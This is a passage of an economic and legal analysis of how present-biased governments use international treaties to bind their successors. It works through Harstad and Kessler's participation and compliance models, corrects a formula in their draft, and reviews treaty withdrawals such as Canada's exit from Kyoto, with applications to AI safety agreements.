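Joining moves the country's own effort from β to this duty. The value of its own effort changes by ½(1 − β)² − ½(m − 1)²s². In addition, each of the m − 1 other members raises its effort by s, and each of those increases is worth s² to the country that joined. Adding these up and multiplying by 2, the country is willing to join if

(1 − β)² + 2(m − 1)s² ≥ (m − 1)²s²

or, after rearranging,

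(m − 1)(m − 3) ≤ (1 − β)²/s²

If β = 1, the right-hand side is zero and the limit is again three members, whatever the spillover ratio. If β is below 1, the right-hand side is positive and the limit may be higher.

The term (1 − β)² comes from the value of commitment. Half of it, ½(1 − β)², equals what today's government would gain if its successors made an effort of 1 instead of β. This commitment gain is the same however many countries join. The net loss from taking on other countries' interests increases with every member after the third, so the treaty can grow until that loss equals the commitment gain.

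With β = 0.7 and a spillover ratio of 0.1, the commitment gain is 0.045. The third country to join gains all of this, the fourth gains 0.03, and the fifth gains 0.005. A sixth would lose 0.03 by joining, so the treaty has five members.

The duty in this treaty is 1.4, which is twice business as usual (0.7) and 40% more than today's government would have chosen for its successors if it could have dictated their effort (1). A deep agreement always overshoots in this way because it makes each member work for the others' benefit too. When spillovers are small, the overshoot is small, and the treaty mostly gets the successor to do what today's government already wants. When a unit of effort helps every country equally, a treaty with three members already sets a duty of 3, and the gain from moving a successor from 0.7 to 1 is minor by comparison.

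### A discrepancy in the draft's formula

Solving the inequality for m gives a limit of

m ≤ 2 + √(1 + (1 − β)²/(ε/γ)²)

Harstad and Kessler's September 2024 draft has (1 − β²) where this formula has (1 − β)². Their proof supports (1 − β)². It starts from the same inequality and is correct until a late step, where it replaces (βγ)² − 2βγ² with −(βγ)². The two expressions are equal only if β is 0 or 1. The printed formula is therefore correct when there is no bias, which may be why the error is easy to miss.

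A numerical example leads to the same conclusion. At β = 0.7 and a spillover ratio of 0.1, the printed formula allows nine members. The duty would then be 1.8, and a member's own effort would be worth 1.8 − 1.62 = 0.18 to its government. The extra effort the other eight make because it is a member adds 0.08, for a total of 0.26. Under business as usual, the country's own effort is worth 0.7 − 0.245 = 0.455, so each of the nine would prefer to leave.

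Harstad's chapter contains the same printed formula. The abstract of Harstad and Kessler's 2025 article contains no formula. Its claim that present bias raises the number of members, especially when spillovers are limited, is true with either version. The table gives both limits, rounded down to whole countries.

| β | Spillover ratio (ε/γ) | Limit that the derivation supports | Limit as printed in the draft |
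|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 3 | 6 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 5 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 7 | 10 |

With the correction, present bias does much less to bring countries into deep agreements. A mild bias of β = 0.9 adds no countries in any of these cases. For a fourth country to join, the spillover ratio must be below about 0.17 if β = 0.7 and below about 0.06 if β = 0.9.

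If the harm is entirely global (ε = γ), the limit stays at three members under both formulas, however strong the bias. A fourth member would require (1 − β)² to be at least 3, but it can never exceed 1. How well this case describes AI depends on how much of the benefit of a country's safety effort stays within that country.

Universal membership of a deep agreement is also harder than the draft suggests. With eleven countries and a spillover ratio of 0.1, all of them join only if β is about 0.11 or lower, but the condition printed in the draft would be satisfied at 0.45. For all 195 members of a treaty the size of the Paris Agreement to join at β = 0.7, the spillover ratio would have to be below 0.002. Present bias therefore can't explain a deep agreement of that size unless the problem is almost entirely domestic.

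### Agreements with a fixed mandate

Present bias raises participation much more in fixed-mandate agreements, which Harstad and Kessler call conventions. In these treaties, each member's duty stays the same however many countries join. In their model, a neutral party proposes a specific increase over business as usual. Countries may sign at any time, and their duty begins in the period after they sign.

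Without present bias, no country would sign a treaty with a fixed mandate. In a deep agreement, a country accepts a duty because the other members will do more in return. Under a fixed mandate, the other members do no more than they would have done anyway, so a country that signed would only be forcing itself to make an effort it didn't want.

With present bias, a government may sign even if no other country does. Today's government wants an effort of 1 from its successors and expects β. Because its losses are symmetrical around 1, an effort of 2 − β is exactly as bad as an effort of β, and it prefers everything in between to business as usual. At β = 0.7 it would accept any mandate up to 1.3. Expressed as a rise over business as usual, the highest acceptable mandate is

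(2 − β)/β − 1 = 2(1 − β)/β

That rise is 22% at β = 0.9, 86% at β = 0.7 and 200% at β = 0.5. A government would most prefer a rise half as large, which is 43% at β = 0.7.

This formula includes neither the spillover ratio nor the number of countries. Since the countries are identical, either all of them sign or none does. One country's departure gives the others no reason to leave, because their duties and their reasons for accepting them stay the same. In the abstract of their 2025 version, Harstad and Kessler use this to explain why a treaty need not unravel if, for example, the United States leaves the Paris Agreement.

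In the example with eleven countries, β = 0.7 and a spillover ratio of 0.1, suppose each country makes one unit of effort under business as usual, so the total without a treaty is 11. Under a deep agreement, five members make two units each and six outsiders make one each, for a total of 16. A fixed mandate at the 86% limit brings in all eleven countries, for a total of 20.4. Every government prefers the fixed mandate, including the six that would have stayed out of the deep agreement.

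This ranking doesn't always hold. If the harm is wholly global and there are eleven countries, the three members of a deep agreement have such demanding duties that total effort is 20.9, slightly more than under the fixed mandate. The eight outsiders then prefer the deep agreement because they get most of its benefits without taking on its duties. With twelve or more countries, the fixed mandate produces more effort.

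Neither treaty comes close to the jointly best total of 31.4 in the example with small spillovers. The draft gives a condition for a fixed mandate to reach the jointly best effort, and here too the printed version is too generous. Harstad and Kessler print

β ≤ 1/(1 + (n − 1)ε/2γ)

Their definition of the jointly best effort divides by β, and this condition follows only if one leaves that division out. On the scale used above, the jointly best effort is 1 + (n − 1)s and the highest acceptable mandate is 2 − β. The condition should therefore be

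β ≤ 1 − (n − 1)ε/γ

With eleven countries and a spillover ratio of 0.1, any β up to 0.67 would satisfy the printed condition. The corrected condition would require β to be zero, meaning that the government gave the future no weight. So a fixed mandate can bring every country into a treaty, but it usually can't get them to do as much as would be best for them together.

An AI treaty of this type might require each member to spend 50% more on testing frontier models than it otherwise would. If the model applied to AI, a government would sign if its β was 0.8 or lower. It would be hard to know what a government would otherwise have spent, since it could announce a low figure and then promise an increase that cost it nothing.

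### Wetlands, turtles and the countries that sign

Harstad and Kessler's main example of a fixed mandate is the Ramsar Convention on Wetlands. According to their draft, it came into force in 1975 with 23 signatory countries and has grown to 172 parties. To join, a country must designate at least one wetland on its territory for the convention's list, and it must then manage its listed sites. The list now has more than 2,400 sites, covering over 2.5 million square kilometres.

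In the standard game, a country has no reason to join Ramsar, because its joining doesn't cause the existing parties to protect more wetlands. Present bias gives a government a reason to join, because listing a wetland makes it harder for a successor to drain it, and the country itself gets most of the wetland's benefits, such as flood protection and fishing. The Inter-American Convention for the Protection and Conservation of Sea Turtles has a similar design. Its members promise to protect habitat and prevent people from catching turtles or trading in their eggs. It came into effect in 2001 with 11 signatory countries and now has 16.

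Ramsar's growth fits the theory, but it also fits several others. A country can meet the entry requirement with a single wetland, perhaps one it already protected, in which case joining takes little effort and binds nobody to anything new. The convention also offers its members support and resources, as Harstad and Kessler note. A better test than the number of members would be whether governments that expected to lose office listed more sites, or listed sites that their opponents wanted to develop.

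The theory also predicts that if countries differ in their present bias, a given mandate attracts those with the strongest bias (the lowest β). When the bias comes from turnover, these are polarized countries with insecure governments. Harstad and Kessler point out that democracies are indeed more likely than autocracies to join environmental treaties, and that countries become more likely to join as they turn democratic.

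This is better evidence than the size of Ramsar, because the theory predicted this difference between countries. But democracies differ from autocracies in many other ways, and Harstad's chapter offers several possible explanations for the pattern, since it covers lobbying and elections as well as turnover.

If this prediction holds for AI, a fixed mandate would appeal most to governments that trust their successors least, and those may not be the governments whose safety effort matters most. China, one of the two leading countries in frontier AI, has had the same ruling party since 1949, so political turnover would give its leaders little reason to join, although they might have present bias from other sources.

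### Why the duties must start after signature

All of these results assume that the duties begin one period after a government joins. If the treaty took effect at once, the government that signed would also have to fulfill these duties, and it would give that burden full weight. Harstad and Kessler conclude that fewer countries would then join. In a lecture on carbon pricing, Harstad (2025) similarly recommends that negotiators settle future decisions and leave present ones alone.

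The delay matters more for shorter treaties. With β = 0.7, δ = 0.9 and a treaty that never ends, an immediate start lowers the highest acceptable mandate from 86% to 74%, according to a calculation from the draft's payoffs. The drop is modest because the treaty binds the signing government for only one period and its successors for all the others. If the treaty covered only the current period and the next, an immediate start would lower the limit to 33%.

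How long a treaty must delay its duties depends on where the bias comes from. If a government is tempted by the present in the way individuals are, it would find a year's delay attractive even if it expected to remain in office. If the bias comes from turnover, the duties would have to start after the next election, because a party with three safe years ahead of it would itself have to fulfill any that started next year.

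A late start has drawbacks that the model leaves out. Nobody makes any extra effort in the meantime, and each government that takes office before the start date can push it back, as the EU did with its duties for high-risk AI systems. A duty written for today's AI models may also be poorly suited to those in use five years from now.

The model also leaves out the work of ratifying a treaty, which falls on the government of the day. In the five-member example, the fifth country's gain from joining is only a ninth of the commitment gain, so even a small immediate burden could keep it out.

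### When a government can bind its successors at home

A treaty offers a commitment gain only because a government can't otherwise secure the policy it wants. If a government could pass a law that fixed its successors' effort at 1, it would get the whole commitment gain without a treaty, and a treaty could add only the usual exchange of effort between countries. Harstad and Kessler show that a deep agreement would then again have at most three members, and a fixed-mandate agreement would have none.

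A domestic law that works only in part can still remove most of the commitment gain, because the gain depends on the square of the shortfall. For example, a law that raised the successors' effort from 0.7 to 0.9 would remove two thirds of the shortfall but eight ninths of the commitment gain. At a spillover ratio of 0.1, the limit for a deep agreement would fall from five members to three. If the model applied to them, countries with durable safety laws would therefore have less reason to join a treaty to bind their successors. They might still join because of what other countries would do in return.

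Harstad and Kessler draw on work by Geir Asheim (1997) to give a reason why domestic commitments are often weak. A promise to oneself needs a penalty for breaking it. If a government breaks a domestic promise, its successor decides whether to impose the penalty, and would rather waive it and make a new promise. Governments that foresee this have no reason to fear the penalty. Under a treaty, a government that wants to start again has to persuade the other members, who may have no interest in waiving the penalty.

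Some domestic measures last because they give people a reason to defend them. Harstad's chapter cites research by Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen on how "green" governments may support renewable energy to build an industry that will later resist a change of policy. A law requiring outside audits of frontier models might work the same way, since the auditing firms would lobby against its repeal.

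A treaty can also help a government commit itself against companies at home. In another of the models in Harstad's chapter, firms can pay F for technology that makes a country's effort cheaper, but they will do so only if they believe the government will insist on a high level of effort. Without a commitment they don't invest, because the government would respond to their high costs by asking for less. If a treaty makes the demand credible, a country is willing to join as long as

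(m − 1)(m − 3) ≤ 2(ak − F)/a²

Here a is the value of a unit of effort, k is the extra cost that the investment removes, and ak − F is the country's net gain from the investment. The left-hand side is the same as in the game with present bias, and the right-hand side is again the value of being able to commit. For example, if the net gain is 4a², the treaty can have five members.

In this version, a treaty can have more than three members even if spillovers aren't small, since the chapter assumes a wholly global benefit. This version might suit AI safety in one respect, because developers may delay building costly safeguards while they think governments will relent. But firms can lobby about whether to join a treaty as well as about how strict domestic rules should be. According to Harstad's chapter, Carmen Marchiori and colleagues (2017) studied both kinds of lobbying. They found that a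 government's wish to resist lobbies can enlarge a treaty, but the result was quite different once the industry could lobby against membership itself.

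## When would a later government comply?

The analysis so far assumes that treaty members keep their promises. But a later government faces the same temptation to underinvest in safety that made its predecessor want a treaty. If today's government can't trust a later one to fund a testing laboratory, it seems odd to trust that government to obey a treaty that requires one.

Harstad and Kessler argue that a later government may comply in order to keep its own successors bound. It would prefer to do little itself while every government after it complies fully. But if one breach ends the agreement, it must either comply or save the cost now and expect later governments to return to business as usual. If this is enough to make it comply, the agreement is self-enforcing, meaning that each party complies because it does better that way, without an outside enforcer.

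### What a government gains and loses by defecting

A government defects when it makes only its business-as-usual effort instead of the effort a deep agreement requires. In Harstad and Kessler's proof, its country then stays at business as usual permanently. With probability q, all the other members also return to business as usual from the next period on. Otherwise, they continue as if no one had defected.

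A later government deciding whether to comply weighs what it would save by cutting safety effort, now and in every later period, against the benefits its country would lose at home and the extra effort it might lose from other members.

In the five-member treaty from the participation game, with β = 0.7 and a spillover ratio of 0.1, the duty is 1.4 and business as usual is 0.7, on a scale where 1 is the effort today's government wants from its successors. Harstad and Kessler's figure uses a discount factor of δ = 0.9 and q = 0.5. All later periods together then have a weight of 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, before adjusting for present bias.

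An effort of e costs e²/2 in a later period but e²/(2β) in the current one, because the government gives the present extra weight. Cutting effort from 1.4 to 0.7 therefore saves 1.05 now and 0.735 in each later period, or 7.67 in total. The country loses 0.7 of domestic benefit in every period, including the current one, or 7.0 in total. The four other members may each cut their effort by 0.7 as well. With a spillover ratio of 0.1 and a probability of one half, the expected loss from their cuts is 0.14 per later period, or 1.26 in total. The combined losses of 8.26 exceed the saving of 7.67, so the government complies.

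The table repeats the calculation for a government with no bias and for one with an extreme bias. The unit of payoff changes with β, so only figures in the same row can be compared.

| β | Business as usual | Saving on effort | Benefit lost at home | Expected loss from other members | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4.80 | 4.00 | 0.72 | Defect |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 7.67 | 7.00 | 1.26 | Comply |
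| 0.15 | 0.15 | 15.18 | 12.50 | 2.25 | Defect |

The unbiased government defects by a narrow margin. It wants its country to make an effort of 1, now and later, so it would rather not meet the required 1.4. Only the other members' reaction could deter it, and at even odds that falls just short.

If the government with β = 0.7 leaves the treaty, its successors will do too little, which it considers almost as bad as their doing too much. The other members would also cut their effort from 1.4 to 0.7, rather than to 1, so the agreement is now worth keeping. A government with β = 0.15, however, weighs effort today almost seven times as heavily as effort later, so no later punishment is enough to make it stay.

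Harstad and Kessler's general condition for compliance is

(1 − q)(m − 1)ε/γ ≤ [(δ(1 + β) − 1)/(2δ)] × [(1 + (m − 1)ε/γ)/β − 1]

The left-hand side grows with the chance that the others carry on after a breach, since a defector would then still benefit from their effort. The last bracket is the proportion by which the duty exceeds business as usual, which is always positive. So if there is any chance that the others will carry on, the bracket before it must be positive too, and that requires

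β > 1/δ − 1

A government complies only if it gives more weight to all later periods combined than to the present one. With δ = 0.9, β must be above 0.11, which is easy to satisfy. With δ = 0.7, β must be above 0.43, and with δ at 0.5 or below, no government complies.

The length of a period matters because the other members respond only in the period after a breach. If δ is 0.9 per year but a response takes four years, the discount factor per period is about 0.66, and β must be above 0.52 for the government to comply.

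### Why moderate bias helps and strong bias hurts

For δ = 0.9 and q = 0.5, the condition simplifies to

(m − 1)ε/γ ≤ (9β − 1)(1 − β)

The factor 1 − β shrinks as the bias weakens, because a government that trusts its successors loses little when the treaty stops binding them. The factor 9β − 1 shrinks as the bias grows, because the government cares less about anything that happens later. Their product is largest at a β of about 0.56, so the compliance limit rises and then falls as β increases. At a spillover ratio of 0.1, the condition gives the following limits, rounded down to whole countries. The participation limits use the corrected formula.

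| β | Largest treaty that countries would join | Largest treaty that members would keep | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | None | None |
| 0.9 | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| 0.7 | 5 | 16 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 18 | 7 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 7 | 7 |

A treaty has to satisfy both limits, so the smaller one determines its size. For β between about 0.24 and 0.97, the participation limit is smaller, and the high point of the hump does not affect the treaty's size. Harstad and Kessler's figure shows a larger treaty over much of this range because it uses the participation formula as printed.

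Mild bias matters more for compliance than for membership. At β = 0.9, the treaty still has the usual three members, but they would comply with it, whereas three unbiased countries would not. At β = 0.2, ten countries would join if they expected everyone to comply, but only seven could rely on one another to comply.

Models of public debt also predict that strong present bias leads to broken rules. In *Public debt rule breaking by time-inconsistent voters* (Arawatari and Ono, 2020), a country can break its debt rule at an extra cost, and only strongly present-biased countries do so.

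### Two countries and a global harm

Present bias can also help members comply with a treaty when it can't increase membership. If the harm is wholly global (ε = γ), a deep agreement never has more than three members, however strong the bias. The example here has only two countries, with δ = 0.9 and q = 0.5 as before. It is calculated from Harstad and Kessler's condition and does not appear in their draft.

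Both countries would join, and each would have a duty of 2. Without present bias, a country that defects would save 15 in effort but lose 10 in benefits at home and an expected 4.5 from the other country's response, so both would defect. At β = 0.7, the saving is 18.3 and the losses total 18.85, so both comply. In general, compliance requires (9β − 1)(1 − β) to be at least 1, which is true for β between about 0.26 and 0.85.

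With three members, the duty would rise to 3 and the expression would have to reach 2. It never gets above 1.78, so no degree of present bias would make a three-member treaty hold.

If the model applied to AI, the two-country case might describe an agreement between the two leading powers on a risk that would hurt both wherever it began. But at β = 0.7 the losses exceed the saving by only 3%, and the 50% chance of a response is an assumption.

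### After a breach that goes unpunished

The hump depends on what happens at home after a breach. Even if q is zero, so that no other member ever responds, Harstad and Kessler's condition still allows a treaty with three members when δ = 0.9, β = 0.7 and the spillover ratio is 0.1. Each government complies because it believes that if it breaks the treaty, its own successors will never comply again.

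That belief could be reasonable, because the first breach may show whether the other members respond at all. If they don't, the government's successors learn that they can ignore the treaty without consequences. But a later government might also treat the breach as a lapse and resume complying.

Harstad's chapter makes this second assumption in a model without present bias. A country defects once, and with probability q the others detect it and cooperation ends. If they don't detect it, everyone carries on, including the defector. An unbiased country then complies with a deep agreement if q is at least 1/δ − 1. Adding present bias to this version, with duties chosen as in Harstad and Kessler's model, changes the condition to

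q ≥ (1/δ − 1)/β

In this version, present bias only makes compliance harder. With δ = 0.9, an unbiased government (β = 1) complies if q is at least 0.11. The threshold rises to 0.16 at β = 0.7, 0.22 at β = 0.5 and 0.56 at β = 0.2.

This is also the usual result in simpler games. Chade, Prokopovych and Smith (2008), in *Repeated games with present-biased preferences*, studied players who meet repeatedly and can punish one another for past behaviour. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate, more present bias can only reduce the range of outcomes the players can sustain. They found that this can fail in other games.

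Even if the agreement lapses permanently, as Harstad and Kessler assume, bias helps compliance only when the other members are fairly unlikely to respond. If the probability of a response, q, is at least 1/(2δ) (0.56 when δ = 0.9), an unbiased government complies with a deep agreement of any size, so bias cannot improve compliance. Their example uses q = 0.5, just below that threshold. The safer conclusion is that a moderately biased successor may well comply. Whether it is more likely to comply than an unbiased one depends on assumptions that nobody has tested for AI.

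A breach can have lasting effects at home if someone there stops trusting the government. *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and Domestic Policy Credibility* (Conconi and Perroni, 2003) models this with two countries that tax pollution, where private firms are the ones who lose trust. Firms invest in clean technology if they expect a high tax on emissions. Once they have invested, the government is tempted to lower the tax because it falls more heavily on some households than on others. A government that needs the trust of both its firms and its treaty partner has more to lose by breaking its word, so its inability to commit at home can help it cooperate abroad.

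Conconi and Perroni (2009), in *Do credible domestic institutions promote credible international agreements?*, add that this is more likely the larger the spillovers between countries. Harstad and Kessler, by contrast, find that present bias helps most when spillovers are small. The difference matters for AI because the risks that most worry treaty advocates would cross borders. Conconi and Perroni don't consider AI, but AI developers might correspond to the firms in their analysis.

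A lapse at home may also be temporary. Halac and Yared (2022), in *Fiscal Rules and Discretion under Limited Enforcement*, study a present-biased government that obeys a spending rule only because it fears the penalty. If nobody outside the government enforces the rule, the penalty is a temporary period of overspending. If a treaty's only penalty were a few years of business as usual, that penalty would deter less than the permanent lapse in Harstad and Kessler's model.

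### Would the other members carry out the threat?

The other members can deter a breach only if they would respond to one, but a response may hurt them as much as the defector. If the five-member treaty collapsed, each country would lose 0.245 per period, including the four that had complied. All five would then gain by forgiving the breach and restarting the treaty, so a government that expected this would have little reason to fear retaliation.

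The four could instead carry on without the defector. Their duty would fall from 1.4 to 1.3 and each would lose only 0.065 per period, so this threat is easier to believe. But the defector would lose 0.005 per period, or 0.045 over all later periods. It would gain 0.35 from breaking the treaty in the first period alone, even after subtracting the benefits its country loses at home. In this example, the four would willingly impose only a punishment too small to deter a breach, because the one that would deter it is unattractive to them.

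According to Harstad and Kessler, punishments can survive renegotiation if they hurt the defector more than the other members, or if the defector has no bargaining power when the parties rebuild the treaty. For example, the other members might readmit the defector only after it had made an extra effort for several years. They would benefit from that effort, so they would have a reason to insist on it.

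Neither arrangement is possible for a purely domestic promise, because a later government can waive the penalty without asking anyone. Under a treaty, it needs the consent of other countries, which may prefer to keep the penalty. Adding more parties can make a waiver harder to get if each of them has to agree to reopen the deal.

If the other members' threats are credible, they can also resolve the conflict between successive governments of one country. Chade and colleagues prove that if players can sustain an outcome at all, they can do so with threats strong enough that no player, given the others' strategies, would want its later self to deviate. Under a treaty backed by such threats, today's government and its successor would agree that complying was best.

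Some evidence suggests that countries react when a partner leaves a treaty. In *Damaged Relations*, Schmidt uses a dataset of all treaties registered with the United Nations to argue that when a state withdraws from a treaty, the other members go on to ratify fewer agreements with it, while reactions among states in general vary a great deal. This penalty falls mainly on the state that left, as it should if it is to survive renegotiation. However, Schmidt studied open withdrawal, and a secret breach might not provoke the same reaction.

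A fixed-mandate agreement provides no such punishment of its own, because it need not collapse when a member leaves. In their draft, Harstad and Kessler nevertheless call these agreements self-enforcing "by construction", because a country that withdraws is worse off in later periods whatever the others do.

That argument works if withdrawal takes effect only in the next period. A government that can breach the agreement today also avoids today's cost of complying, which it does not discount. At β = 0.7 and δ = 0.9, a government would sign a mandate of up to 86% above business as usual, but its successors would comply only with a mandate of up to 74% above. Even that limit assumes that a breach permanently ends compliance at home.

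Because a government can sign at any time, it could ignore its duty this year and sign again with duties starting next year, which would bind everyone except itself. Every later government could do the same. To prevent this, a fixed-mandate agreement needs a notice period for leaving or a penalty for rejoining.

### Breaches that nobody sees

Members determined to punish a breach must still detect it. If they detect 70% of breaches and respond to 70% of those, q is 0.49, close to the value in the example. Small reductions in q from that level have large effects. At β = 0.7, δ = 0.9 and a spillover ratio of 0.1, the largest treaty that members would keep has 16 members at q = 0.5, eight at q = 0.4 and four at q = 0.25. At q = 0.25, compliance limits membership more tightly than participation does, so the five-member treaty fails.

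For AI, q would probably depend on the duty. A legislature usually publishes what it spends on a testing institute, so other countries could see a cut within a year, although a government could keep the budget and give the institute less access to models. A secret training run would be harder to find, and checking for one has drawbacks that matter a great deal in a pause. The same government might therefore keep a promise to fund the institute but break a promise to pause training. A slow response works like a lower discount factor, so inspectors who discover a breach after five years deter much less than those who discover it within months.

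Less demanding duties are easier to enforce. In Harstad's version without present bias, with five members, a wholly global benefit and δ = 0.9, a deep agreement holds if q is at least 0.11. Halving the extra effort it requires lowers the threshold to about 0.04. A country that finds effort especially burdensome will comply only if the chance of detection is higher.

### An impatient successor and one with other values

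All these results assume that the successor wants the same things as the government that signed. The threat of releasing later governments from the treaty gives an impatient successor a reason to comply, because it would lose something it values, but a successor that cares little about safety would welcome the release.

Even a small difference in values can lead a later government to defect. In the five-member example, suppose the next government has the same present bias but values the benefits of safety effort 10% less, and expects its successors to do the same. It then gains 8.15 by defecting and loses 8.06, so it defects. If it placed no value on those benefits, it would lose nothing if the treaty collapsed. It might still comply to protect something else, such as trade or other agreements with the same partners, but not to bind its successors.

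Harstad and Kessler's remark about "green" and "brown" governments is therefore more convincing about why governments sign treaties than about why later governments comply. A "green" government has good reason to bind a "brown" successor, but that successor has the least reason to comply. If a treaty had contained the duties in Biden's executive order on AI, Trump would hardly have kept them for fear that dropping them would also release later presidents. Self-commitment could work in a case like Britain's delayed AI bill, if procrastination explains the delay, because the Labour government has not disowned the bill's aim.

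If present bias comes from political turnover, a successor can also defect simply because its hold on power is secure. Suppose the next government in the five-member example shares its predecessor's goals but is certain to stay in office. It expects to bear the full burden of effort in every later period, so defecting would save it 10.5, more than the 8.26 it would still lose. It would therefore break the treaty, even though the government that signed might have complied because it could lose the next election.

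Some leaders may not want their successors to comply reliably. Harstad's chapter describes incumbents who sign a treaty in such a way that compliance depends on their re-election. The treaty then helps distinguish them from their opponents in the campaign.

A later government that wants to end its obligations may not have to break the agreement, because it may be able to withdraw lawfully, as Canada did from the Kyoto Protocol.

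## How firmly have treaties held later governments?

The Kyoto Protocol allows any member to withdraw on a year's notice, as Canada did. If Canada had stayed in and ignored its target, it would have been in breach. Its change of government would not have excused the breach, because a treaty binds the state regardless of who governs it.

The general rules come from the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), which the United States has never ratified but accepts in large part as customary law. Article 26 requires parties to a treaty in force to perform it in good faith. Under Article 27, a state can't use its domestic law as an excuse for breaking a treaty, so a new parliament can't end a treaty duty by repealing the statute that implemented it.

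After the fall of communism, Hungary tried to end a treaty that its communist government had signed with Czechoslovakia in 1977 to build a system of dams on the Danube. Hungary had stopped work on its part in 1989, and in 1992 it declared the treaty over, arguing among other things that political conditions had changed completely. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected this and held that the treaty was still in force, although Slovakia had by then taken Czechoslovakia's place. The treaty bound Hungary's later governments in law, but nobody could make them build the dam at Nagymaros, and Hungary still hasn't built it.

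### Leaving on notice

Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention, a state may leave a treaty as the treaty allows, or at any time if all the parties agree. If a treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 presumes that no state may leave, unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. Even then, the state must give at least twelve months' notice. North Korea tried in 1997 to withdraw from the main UN treaty on civil and political rights, which has no exit clause. The UN Secretary-General replied that withdrawal would need the consent of every other party, and the UN still lists North Korea as a party.

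Most treaties that limit weapons or pollution have an exit clause. Arms-control treaties typically require three or six months' notice and a statement that extraordinary events have endangered the country's supreme interests. The Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement require a year's notice, which a country can't give until it has been bound for three years. The Council of Europe's AI convention requires only about three months' notice.

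For a government that wants to bind its successors, a treaty's notice period matters mostly because an election may fall within it. President Trump gave notice in July 2020 that the United States would leave the World Health Organization (WHO) a year later. President Biden cancelled the notice on his first day in office, so membership never lapsed. The Gambia's government gave notice in November 2016 that it would leave the International Criminal Court, and a new president, Adama Barrow, cancelled it a few months later. A year's notice can therefore protect a treaty from a government near the end of its term, but not from a newly elected one. Trump started the WHO withdrawal again within days of returning to office, and he was still president when it took effect.

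A breach by one party can also release the others. If a treaty has only two parties, Article 60 lets one end or suspend it after a serious breach by the other. In a larger treaty, the other parties must normally agree unanimously before they end or suspend it for everyone. A single member can suspend its own duties towards all the others only if the breach "radically changes the position of every party", as a breach of a disarmament treaty might. Members of most environmental treaties would therefore have to agree unanimously before they could lawfully carry out the threat in Harstad and Kessler's model, which is that everyone returns to business as usual. A pause in frontier AI training would probably be closer to the disarmament case.

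### Who may take a country out

Under international law, a head of state or foreign minister can give notice of withdrawing from a treaty. Whether they first need the legislature's approval depends on domestic law, and this partly determines how well a treaty can bind later governments.

The US Constitution requires the consent of two thirds of the Senate to make a treaty but does not mention leaving one. In December 1978 President Carter announced that he would end the defence treaty with Taiwan, using its one-year notice clause, as part of recognizing the government in Beijing. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued, arguing that Carter needed Congress's approval. In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), the Supreme Court ordered the lower court to dismiss the case without deciding who was right. Four justices considered it a political question for the president and Congress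 to settle. A fifth, Lewis Powell, thought the case premature because Congress had not formally opposed the president.

Since then presidents have acted as if they could withdraw from treaties on their own. George W. Bush left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without a vote in Congress, and Trump has left several treaties in the same way. Congress has passed laws to restrict such withdrawals. A 2019 law required the administration to notify Congress 120 days before giving notice of withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty, which lets its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. The Trump administration gave notice in May 2020 without waiting, and the Justice Department later called the requirement unconstitutional. A 2023 law, which no court has ruled on, forbids the president to leave NATO without the approval of two thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress.

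Courts in other countries have been more willing to decide whether a government can leave a treaty on its own. South Africa's government notified the UN in 2016 that it would leave the International Criminal Court. A South African court ruled in February 2017 that it needed parliament's approval first, and the government revoked the notice the next month. In Britain, the Supreme Court ruled in January 2017 that ministers needed an act of Parliament before they could begin to leave the European Union. Parliament passed one within two months, so requiring the legislature's approval helps only if the legislature is less eager to leave than the government. But in Canada, the Federal Court found in 2012 that the cabinet could take the country out of the Kyoto Protocol by itself.

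American practice also makes some treaties easier to leave than to rejoin. President Obama accepted the Paris Agreement without a Senate vote, and President Biden rejoined it the same way within a month of taking office. If a president leaves a treaty that the Senate approved, a successor who wants to rejoin may need another two-thirds majority in the Senate, though lawyers disagree about whether the original consent still counts. Under current practice, a president could leave either kind of agreement equally quickly, so a government that seeks Senate approval to make a commitment more durable might instead make it harder to restore.

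### What happened when governments left

The table lists some prominent exits. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

| Exit | Notice given | Took effect | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, Kyoto Protocol | December 2011 | 15 December 2012 | Canada paid no penalty for missing its target |
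| United States, INF Treaty | 2 February 2019 | 2 August 2019 | The US tested a previously banned type of missile within weeks |
| United States, Paris Agreement | 4 November 2019 | 4 November 2020 | The US rejoined on 19 February 2021 |
| United States, Open Skies | May 2020 | 22 November 2020 | Russia left in December 2021 |
| United States, WHO | January 2025 | 22 January 2026 | The US left with dues unpaid |
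| United States, Paris Agreement | 27 January 2025 | 27 January 2026 | The US is outside the agreement again |

Canada's case is the closest to the design that Harstad and Kessler recommend, in which duties begin after the government that signs has had time to leave office. Jean Chrétien's Liberal government ratified Kyoto in December 2002 and promised to cut average emissions in 2008–2012 to 6% below their 1990 level. Emissions were well above that when the Liberals lost power in January 2006, so they had left the work to their successors, Stephen Harper's Conservatives, who had little wish to do it. In 2011 the environment minister, Peter Kent, estimated that buying enough emission credits to comply would cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars.

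Under Kyoto's penalty, a country that missed its target would have to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus another 30%. But a country could avoid this by leaving before the next period began, and Canada's withdrawal took effect sixteen days before the first period ended in 2012. Penalties that apply only to countries still in a treaty give governments that miss their targets a reason to leave.

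The Paris Agreement delayed Trump's first withdrawal for most of his term. He announced it in June 2017, but a three-year bar on giving notice held him back until November 2019, and the exit took effect the day after the 2020 election. The delay kept the United States in the agreement but didn't protect its climate policy, because countries choose their own targets and Trump said at once that he would stop carrying out the US target. The bar no longer applied in January 2025, so the second exit took only a year. No other country followed the United States out in 2020, as one would expect if each member's duty doesn't depend on how many others belong.

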